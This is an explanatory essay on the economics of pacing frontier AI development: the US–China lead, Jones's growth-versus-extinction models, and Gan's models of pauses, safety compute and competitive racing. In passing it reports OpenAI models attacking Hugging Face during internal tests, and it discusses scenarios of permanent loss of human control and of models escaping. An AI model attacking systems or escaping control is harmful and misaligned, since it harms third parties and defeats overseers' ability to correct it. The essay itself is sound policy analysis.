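Estimates of the American lead from late 2026 range from about three months to a year. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated that China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026), Epoch AI found a larger gap in cybersecurity. Amodei thinks American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead, according to Parekh. The lead may be longer than comparisons of public models suggest, because OpenAI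 and Anthropic have held back their most powerful models.

Lifland estimates that the 60-to-90-day wait would delay white-collar automation by 3.5 to 5 months, which is longer than a three-month lead but less than half of a 12-month one. Lighter rules are a much smaller concern. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that the safety movement's concrete demands would affect the race by only 1 or 2 percent.

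Each day that American developers waited would probably shrink their lead over China by less than a day. Chinese companies learn partly from American models, so their progress might also slow if they had fewer new ones to copy. Anthropic says China follows so closely because of this imitation and the evasion of American export controls on chips, and argues that stopping both could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. It has a commercial interest in saying so, because these measures would hold back its Chinese competitors.

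In an earlier interview with ChinaTalk, Amodei said it was "absolutely correct" that China would jump ahead if America slowed itself down. He proposed using export controls to build a lead, then using part of it, perhaps six months of a two-year lead, to work on safety. By late 2026 America's lead was much shorter than two years. According to Mowshowitz's summary, Amodei now argues that the lead is still long enough for reasonable precautions and that America has other ways to slow China.

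If America alone slows down for longer than its lead over China, customers can switch to Chinese models. American companies then lose business, but the world loses less output than if both countries slowed down, because people can still get better AI from China. The safety benefit is also smaller, since a Chinese developer may build the dangerous model anyway. If both countries slow down together, neither loses customers to the other, but people everywhere get better models later, so both countries and the rest of the world bear the full economic cost of the delay.

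Lifland believes that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than any American lead, so it would probably require an agreement with China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible to gain time and show China that America was serious. Amodei rejects a pause because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

The two governments have taken a first step by agreeing on a hotline for reporting AI incidents to each other, which Amodei welcomed in November. But neither can use it to check whether a laboratory has stopped a training run. Without a way to check, each country would have to trust the other's word and risk losing its lead.

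## How should growth be weighed against the risk of catastrophe?

Whether a delay is worthwhile depends on the harm it might prevent as well as its cost. Economists compare the two by putting a dollar value on life, which they infer from what people will pay to reduce small risks of death. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. American agencies use about that figure when they judge safety rules.

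### When to stop using a dangerous technology

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), Jones asks how long a society should go on using AI that makes everyone richer but might kill them all. Suppose it uses AI for *T* years. Consumption per person, *c*, grows at a rate *g* each year, and each year brings a risk *δ* (delta) of extinction, so the chance of surviving all *T* years is e^(−*δT*). If *u*(*c*) is a person's wellbeing and death counts as zero, expected wellbeing is proportional to

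e^(−*δT*) × *u*(*c*).

One more year of AI adds a fraction *g* to consumption. That is worth *g* × *c* × *u*′(*c*), where *u*′(*c*) is the wellbeing from one extra dollar. The extra year also puts everything at risk, at an expected cost of *δ* × *u*(*c*). Society should continue until the gain and the cost are equal, which happens when

*u*(*c*) / (*c* × *u*′(*c*)) = *g* / *δ*.

In the United States, a year of life is worth about 6 years of average consumption, because $10 million spread over 40 remaining years is $250,000 a year and average consumption is about $40,000. With 10 percent growth and a 1 percent annual risk of catastrophe, the ratio of growth to risk is 10. Society should therefore keep using AI for now, but a year of life becomes more valuable relative to consumption as people get richer, and society should stop when that value reaches 10 years of consumption.

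The time this takes depends on how quickly the benefit of extra consumption declines. Under logarithmic utility, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, and the value of a year of life is 6 plus the natural logarithm of the factor by which consumption has grown. That value reaches 10 when consumption has grown 55-fold, since the natural logarithm of 55 is about 4. At 10 percent growth a year this takes 40 years, and the total risk of extinction over that period is 1 − e^(−0.4), or 33 percent.

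A small change in the annual risk overturns this answer. At 1.5 percent, society should stop after less than seven years, having run a total risk of just under 10 percent. At 2 percent, the right side is only 5, so society should stop at once. Jones calls the 1 and 2 percent figures "completely made up".

The break-even risk is more useful than the 40-year figure. Since a year of life is now worth 6 years of consumption, using AI is worthwhile only if the annual risk of extinction is below a sixth of the annual growth it adds. The limit is 1.7 percent a year if AI adds 10 percentage points of growth, and 0.5 percent if it adds 3, which is about what Moll and Imas consider reasonable. People who expect only moderate growth from AI therefore have less reason to accept a risk of extinction.

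### Why great wealth may not justify much risk

Logarithmic utility has an odd implication. Wellbeing rises without limit, so a big enough fortune would justify any risk short of certain death. Jones finds this unappealing and also tries formulas in which extra money loses value faster. They have the form

*u*(*c*) = *ū* + *c*^(1−*γ*) / (1 − *γ*),

where *γ* (gamma) measures how fast the value of money falls and *ū* is a constant. Logarithmic utility corresponds to *γ* = 1. If *γ* is 2 and today's consumption counts as 1, wellbeing is 7 − 1/*c*. It is 6 today and can never exceed 7, however rich people become.

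| *γ* | Growth in consumption before stopping | Years of AI use | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55-fold | 40 | 33% |
| 2 | 1.57-fold | 4.5 | 4% |
| 3 | 1.27-fold | 2.4 | 2% |

All three rows assume 10 percent growth and a 1 percent annual risk.

Jones also considers whether society should adopt AI at a one-time risk of extinction or do without it and grow at 2 percent a year. When *γ* is 2, the highest acceptable risk is 7 percent, even if AI would make consumption infinite overnight. Infinite consumption would raise wellbeing from 6 to 7, which would justify a risk of one in seven, or 14 percent, if the alternative were no growth. But growth of 2 percent a year would eventually provide much of the same improvement, which halves the acceptable risk. If AI brings 10 percent growth instead of infinite consumption, the limit is 4.9 percent.

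Values of *γ* above 1 are more common in economics and seem more sensible here, at least for rich countries. Extra income means more to poor people, so they might reasonably accept a higher risk. But the developers who take the risk on everyone's behalf are mostly in one of the richest places in the world.

### Longer lives and the option of waiting

Powerful AI might also cure diseases. Suppose it cuts the annual death rate from 1 percent to 0.5 percent, which raises life expectancy from 100 years to 200. With 10 percent growth, the acceptable one-time risk of extinction then rises from 4.9 to 29 percent if *γ* is 2, and from 1.9 to 26.5 percent if *γ* is 3.

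Most of this increase comes from longer lives, not higher consumption. Jones discounts the future by 1 percent a year. Adding the 1 percent death rate gives 2 percent, so a life is worth 1/0.02 = 50 discounted years. Halving the death rate raises this to 1/0.015, or about 67 years. Because extra years of life don't lose their value the way extra dollars do, a gamble on 67 years is better than a certain 50 as long as the chance of losing everything is below 25 percent.

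The weakness of this argument is its assumption that society must take the gamble now or never. If society could wait, the right comparison would be between AI now and safer AI later. In Jones's example, 0.5 percent of the population dies during each year of waiting, all of whom AI would have saved. If that year cuts the risk of extinction from 10 to 9 percent, it saves an expected 1 percent of the population, or twice as many people. Leaving lost consumption aside, waiting is worthwhile as long as another year would lower the risk by more than half a percentage point. The medical case for speed, which Amodei emphasizes, therefore depends on how much a year's delay would reduce the risk.

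Jones accepts that a delay may be best while the risk can still fall, but he doesn't model a delay. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs* adds pauses to his framework, though such calculations can be fragile. In August 2025 its author announced that the original code had missed the best solutions, and that corrected code found cases in which a pause was worthwhile.

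### How much to spend on reducing the risk

In a later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025), Jones takes it as given that companies will develop AI and asks what society should pay to make it safer. If *s* is the share of GDP that it spends, the best amount satisfies

*s* / (1 − *s*) = *η* × *δ* × *V*.

Here *η* (eta) is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent, *δ* is the risk that remains, and *V* is the value of a person's remaining life, measured in years of consumption.

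In the main case, AI has a 1 percent chance of killing everyone within ten years if society spends nothing to reduce the risk. Spending can eliminate at most half of that risk, and spending a whole year's GDP would eliminate half of the reducible part. At the best level of spending, *η* is 0.275, the remaining risk is 0.67 percent, and *V* is about 103. The right side is therefore 0.275 × 0.0067 × 103 = 0.19, which makes *s* about 16 percent. Jones's exact figure is 15.8 percent of GDP every year for a decade, or more than $13,000 a year for each American.

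Jones compares this figure, which seems absurdly high, with the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up about 4 percent of GDP in the face of a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 percent. He acknowledges that 4 percent wasn't necessarily the right amount.

When Jones changed one assumption at a time, the justified spending on reducing the risk ranged from 5.9 to 29.5 percent of GDP. The lowest figure applies if spending can eliminate only a fifth of the risk, and the highest if society also values future generations equal in number to the people alive today. Across 10 million simulations with randomly chosen assumptions, the average was 8.1 percent, and spending at least 1 percent was justified in about two thirds of them.

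But a third of them justified spending nothing, because the risk was very low or spending did little to reduce it. In the main case, the best amount drops to zero if the starting risk is 0.1 percent instead of 1 percent, or if spending is only a fifth as effective. The results depend heavily on how much spending reduces the risk, which nobody has measured. One percent of American GDP is more than $300 billion a year, and so few people know how to do AI safety research that it would be hard to use that much money well.

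Society can also give up output for safety, as it did during the pandemic. In the extreme growth scenario, a three-month delay costs about $1.5 trillion a year, or $4,400 for each of about 340 million Americans, which adds up to $44,000 each over ten years. With lives valued at $10 million, the delay is worth that much if it lowers the chance of everyone dying by about 0.4 percentage points. In the substantial scenario, where the delay costs less, a reduction of about 0.1 points would be enough. Either reduction is small for someone who thinks the risk is 10 percent, but impossible for someone who thinks it is 0.01 percent, because it is larger than the entire risk.

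### Can cost-benefit analysis handle extinction?

Ordinary cost-benefit analysis works best for small risks. At $10 million per life, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's GDP per head. Avoiding a 10 percent risk would be worth $1 million, which most people could never pay. The $10 million figure comes from choices about much smaller risks, so it can't simply be scaled up. Jones's spending formula partly avoids this problem because it accounts for the fact that giving up another dollar hurts more as people become poorer, and that nobody can spend more than they have.

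A deeper problem is that his models treat a 10 percent chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10 percent of the population, because each person has a 10 percent chance of dying either way. But if 10 percent of people died, the survivors could rebuild and have children, whereas extinction would also prevent every later generation from existing. Anyone who cares whether those generations exist should accept less risk than these models recommend.

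Governments can act before settling how much future people matter. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, argue that standard cost-benefit analysis already justifies spending much more on preventing catastrophes, even if it counts only people alive today. They think the argument from future generations goes too far for a democracy, because it would justify reducing the risk even if that required extreme sacrifices from people alive today. Jones's main estimate of 15.8 percent supports their view, since it gives future generations no weight.

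Giving more weight to the future can justify taking more risk if AI lengthens lives. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones lowers the discount rate in the case where AI makes consumption infinite and *γ* is 2. If AI doesn't lengthen lives, the acceptable risk falls from 7 to 3 percent because there is more future to lose. If AI halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises from 30 to 91 percent, because the model adds up everyone's wellbeing and lower mortality makes the population grow faster for ever. The potential gain therefore becomes enormous.

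The 91 percent figure is a poor guide to policy because it again rests on the assumption that society can never find a safer way to lengthen lives. If people could develop the same medicine with little risk by waiting 50 years, someone who cared greatly about the distant future would choose to wait.

### Learning by waiting or by using

Waiting is more valuable if society learns something in the meantime. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy in which each industry can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may prove disastrous, and an industry that has adopted it may be unable to switch back. Schools, for example, might be unable to remove chatbots after discovering that they harm learning.

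In the model, society becomes more confident that the technology is safe as time passes without a disaster. Suppose people initially see a 20 percent chance that the technology is disastrous, and that if it is, this would become apparent at a rate of 10 percent a year. After ten years without a disaster, they would put the chance at about 8 percent. The best policy is therefore to adopt the technology slowly at first, starting with the industries where it could do the least harm.

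Faster productivity growth can be a reason to adopt a technology more slowly. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong, so the damage grows as fast as the technology's productivity. If an industry cannot stop using a harmful technology, the value today of all its future losses is proportional to 1/(*ρ* − *g*), where *ρ* (rho) is the discount rate and *g* is the technology's growth rate. With a discount rate of 5 percent, raising growth from 2 to 4 percent raises this factor from 33 to 100, so the possible loss triples while the gain from using the technology this year stays the same.

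Delay also sacrifices a smaller share of the total benefit when growth is fast, because more of the benefit lies in the future. But faster growth makes the new technology better than the old one sooner, which is a reason to adopt it and can outweigh the need for caution in the early years. The case for delay also requires the damage to exceed the benefits and to be potentially irreversible. If industries could always switch back to the old technology, they would not risk getting stuck with the new one.

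In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024), the economist Joshua Gans disputes the assumption that time alone reveals harm and considers harms that people discover only by using AI. Suppose AI brings benefits worth 100 in each of two periods and has a 60 percent chance of doing damage worth 200 in each. Using it in the first period loses 20 on average (100 − 0.6 × 200) but shows whether it is harmful. There is a 40 percent chance that it is safe, in which case society gains another 100 in the second period, worth 90 today. The expected gain is −20 + 0.4 × 90 = 16, so society should try the technology even though it will probably prove harmful.

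That works only if society can stop. If it has to go on using the technology in the second period, it loses 38 on average and should never have started. When the chance of harm is 50 percent and adoption is irreversible, the best choice is a trial at half scale, which may reveal the harm without committing everyone. (These numbers come from the model's basic equations, because the exact thresholds in Gans's January 2024 draft contain algebra errors.)

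Both arguments can be right about different dangers. Gans's approach suits mistakes in customer service or schoolwork, which a test may miss and a company or school can often correct. It doesn't suit a permanent loss of human control, because nobody could then use what they learned. Developers can also learn a lot without a public release, as when OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during internal tests.

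Acemoglu and Lensman mainly support limits on where people use AI. They suggest barring it from the most dangerous industries until the risk is low enough, if taxes can't vary by industry. Unlike pacing, such a ban could leave frontier development untouched.

### How much safety could extra time buy?

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University (not Joshua Gans), published a series of papers in late 2026 on slowing frontier development. The papers share a model of the period between AI that can do all of a developer's programming and AI that surpasses top experts at nearly every mental task. In the model, if development continues at full speed, this period lasts 18 months and carries a 75 percent chance that people permanently lose control of AI. Both figures come from the AI Futures Project, which favours a long slowdown.

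A developer initially uses 50 percent of its computing power for research on stronger models, 5 percent for safety research and 45 percent for serving customers. Its total computing power doubles every six months. Danger comes both from having a powerful model and from advancing to a stronger one. Safety research builds up knowledge, and each month of it at the usual level reduces all later danger by 8.3 percent.

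Most of the danger comes in the last three months, so knowledge gained early is especially valuable. In the model, a one-year pause at the start lowers the risk from 75 to 40 percent. Gan chose the productivity of safety research to produce that 40 percent, which is the AI Futures Project's estimate for a regime of strict safety assessments, so the result doesn't show that a pause would work.

Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, asks who should give up the computing power for extra safety research. Taking it from research on stronger models slows development, which gives safety researchers more time but makes customers wait longer for better AI, while taking it from customers leaves the schedule unchanged. If customers can lose up to 11.5 percent of the value of their services over 18 months, moving their computing power into safety work early cuts the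 risk of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent, or from 25 to 14 percent if the initial risk is lower. None of the tested policies that also slow development lowers the risk by more than one additional percentage point.

A government could therefore require more safety research without slowing frontier development. Whether the computing power for it should come from customers depends on what happens to that power when the safety research is finished. In the main case, taking it from customers causes the smaller loss only if they would then receive more than 63.5 percent of it. The answer also changes if developers already put more than 64 percent of their computing power into research on stronger models. Gan cites one developer's 2026 accounts, in which at least 73 percent of spending on computing went to things other than serving paying customers. For a company like that, slowing research would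 cause the smaller loss.

### Can a government limit both risk and delay?

Some pacing proposals would cap the monthly risk of catastrophe and limit how far development can fall behind schedule. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) shows that a government may be unable to meet both limits. Gan's example caps the risk at about 1.6 percent a month for each of three companies and the delay at one year.

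Without any safety research, the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the cap allows. Safety research would have to halve the danger nearly six times. Each halving takes 2.9 months even with all computing power devoted to it, so the work would take at least 17 months. The schedule allows 30 months, the original 18 plus the year of delay. If safety research is less than 57 percent as productive as Gan assumes, it would take more than 30 months, and no policy could meet both the cap and the schedule.

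One policy that can work is to spend the first year entirely on safety research and then follow the original development schedule. Computing power quadruples during that year, so the developer can repeat its planned research with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and use the rest for safety research. The developer keeps both promises if safety research is at least 69 percent as productive as Gan assumes, and the remaining risk is 8 percent or less. But customers get no service for 30 months and lose 13 percent of the value they would have received over five years.

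Slowing AI development can also raise the risk of catastrophe. If safety research achieves nothing, a slower developer spends more time with dangerous models. In Gan's example, requiring developers to reserve minimum shares of computing power for customers and safety research would then raise the risk by 5.4 percentage points. One pacing proposal would make developers use nine-month-old models for their research, and a longer lag of 21 months would raise the risk by 16.8 points.

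Even at the assumed productivity, a pause that begins after about month 16 raises the risk if safety research stays at its usual level, because the current model is already very dangerous and little development remains for the pause to make safer. This is a reason to prepare early, though a government may not know which month it is in.

Nobody knows how much safer a 12-month pause would make AI, but businesses would know when it ends. A cap on monthly risk would limit the danger, but development might have to stop for years if safety research goes badly. Business groups that want predictable rules might therefore prefer a fixed pause, even though a cap sounds more flexible.

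### Why each developer moves too fast

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) adds competition by modeling three developers that race for a commercial prize. A catastrophe caused by any of them destroys the value of all three. Each developer counts only a third of the danger its speed adds but keeps the whole benefit of getting ahead.

The model measures the least reduction in danger that would persuade a developer to accept another month of delay. For a developer in the race, it is

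*Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*.

With three developers (*N*), a monthly discount rate (*r*) of 0.25 percent, a 7.5 percent advantage from a month's head start (*κ*) and half the industry's value going to the winner (*π*), the formula gives 0.75 + 7.5, or about 8.3 percent. If one rule bound all three developers, none would gain a head start and they would take the full danger into account, so they would accept a month's delay for a reduction of just 0.25 percent.

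Developers who race finish in 18 months, with a 75 percent risk of catastrophe. At the pace that is best for them jointly, they finish in 69 months, with a 6 percent risk. If only one developer slows to that pace, the risk falls by 18 percentage points to 57 percent, about a quarter of the reduction from a common rule.

Gan also applies the model to the White House accord, which requires audits but sets no speed limit. If the audits made every developer raise its safety research from 5 to 25 percent of computing power, the risk would fall only to 54 percent. Safer models make it less dangerous to go faster, so developers would race harder and undo part of the improvement. With the same amount of safety research and a common speed limit, the risk would be 4 percent.

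Even without a common rule, the race in the model would end if developers published every discovery immediately, because none could get ahead. In practice, publication is slower and less complete, and it would also help foreign rivals, which the model leaves out.

The 69-month schedule maximises the developers' own value without counting what customers lose by waiting more than four extra years or the harm a catastrophe would do to everyone else, so it is not a recommendation for society. Developers would put only 0.06 percent of their computing power into research on stronger models, which is close to a halt. If the rule could delay the final model by no more than a year, the risk would still be 47 percent. Gan also chose the strength of competition so that racing developers would devote half their computing power to research. The model therefore can't be used to measure how intense the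 real race is, though it does show why a common rule could help.

### What if the risk estimates are wrong?

All these models require a probability of catastrophe, which nobody can calculate from past extinctions. Surveys of AI researchers give medians of 5 to 10 percent, while the AI Futures Project's estimate is 75 percent. The numbers aren't directly comparable, because only the 75 percent estimate assumes a full-speed race to superhuman AI, but the disagreement is clearly large.

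Some of Gan's results still hold with a much lower estimate of the risk. If the risk at full speed is 25 percent, a common rule still reduces it to about 4 percent, although competition explains less of the gap. If the government lowers the risk cap in proportion to the risk, the conditions for keeping both the cap and a deadline don't change. But if the risk is below about 12 percent, the racing model can no longer explain why developers would devote exactly half their computing power to research. They might still race, but at a different speed from the one Gan assumes.

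Jones's stopping rule is more sensitive to the risk estimate. If the risk is 5 percent over ten years, or about 0.5 percent a year, and AI brings 10 percent growth, the rule favours using AI. With the AI Futures Project's estimate of 75 percent over 18 months, it favours stopping immediately under any of his assumptions about the value of money. The disagreement over risk is about how AI will behave, so better economics can't resolve it.

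Researchers have a better chance of measuring what safety work achieves, for example by testing whether a new method stops models from escaping and whether it still works on stronger models. Such evidence would have economic value even if the overall risk remained unknown. In Gan's example, customers' five-year losses are 13 percent when the government can be sure only that safety research is at least 69 percent as productive as assumed. If the government could be sure that the research was at least as productive as assumed, it could reduce those losses to 4.1 percent while keeping the same risk cap and deadline.
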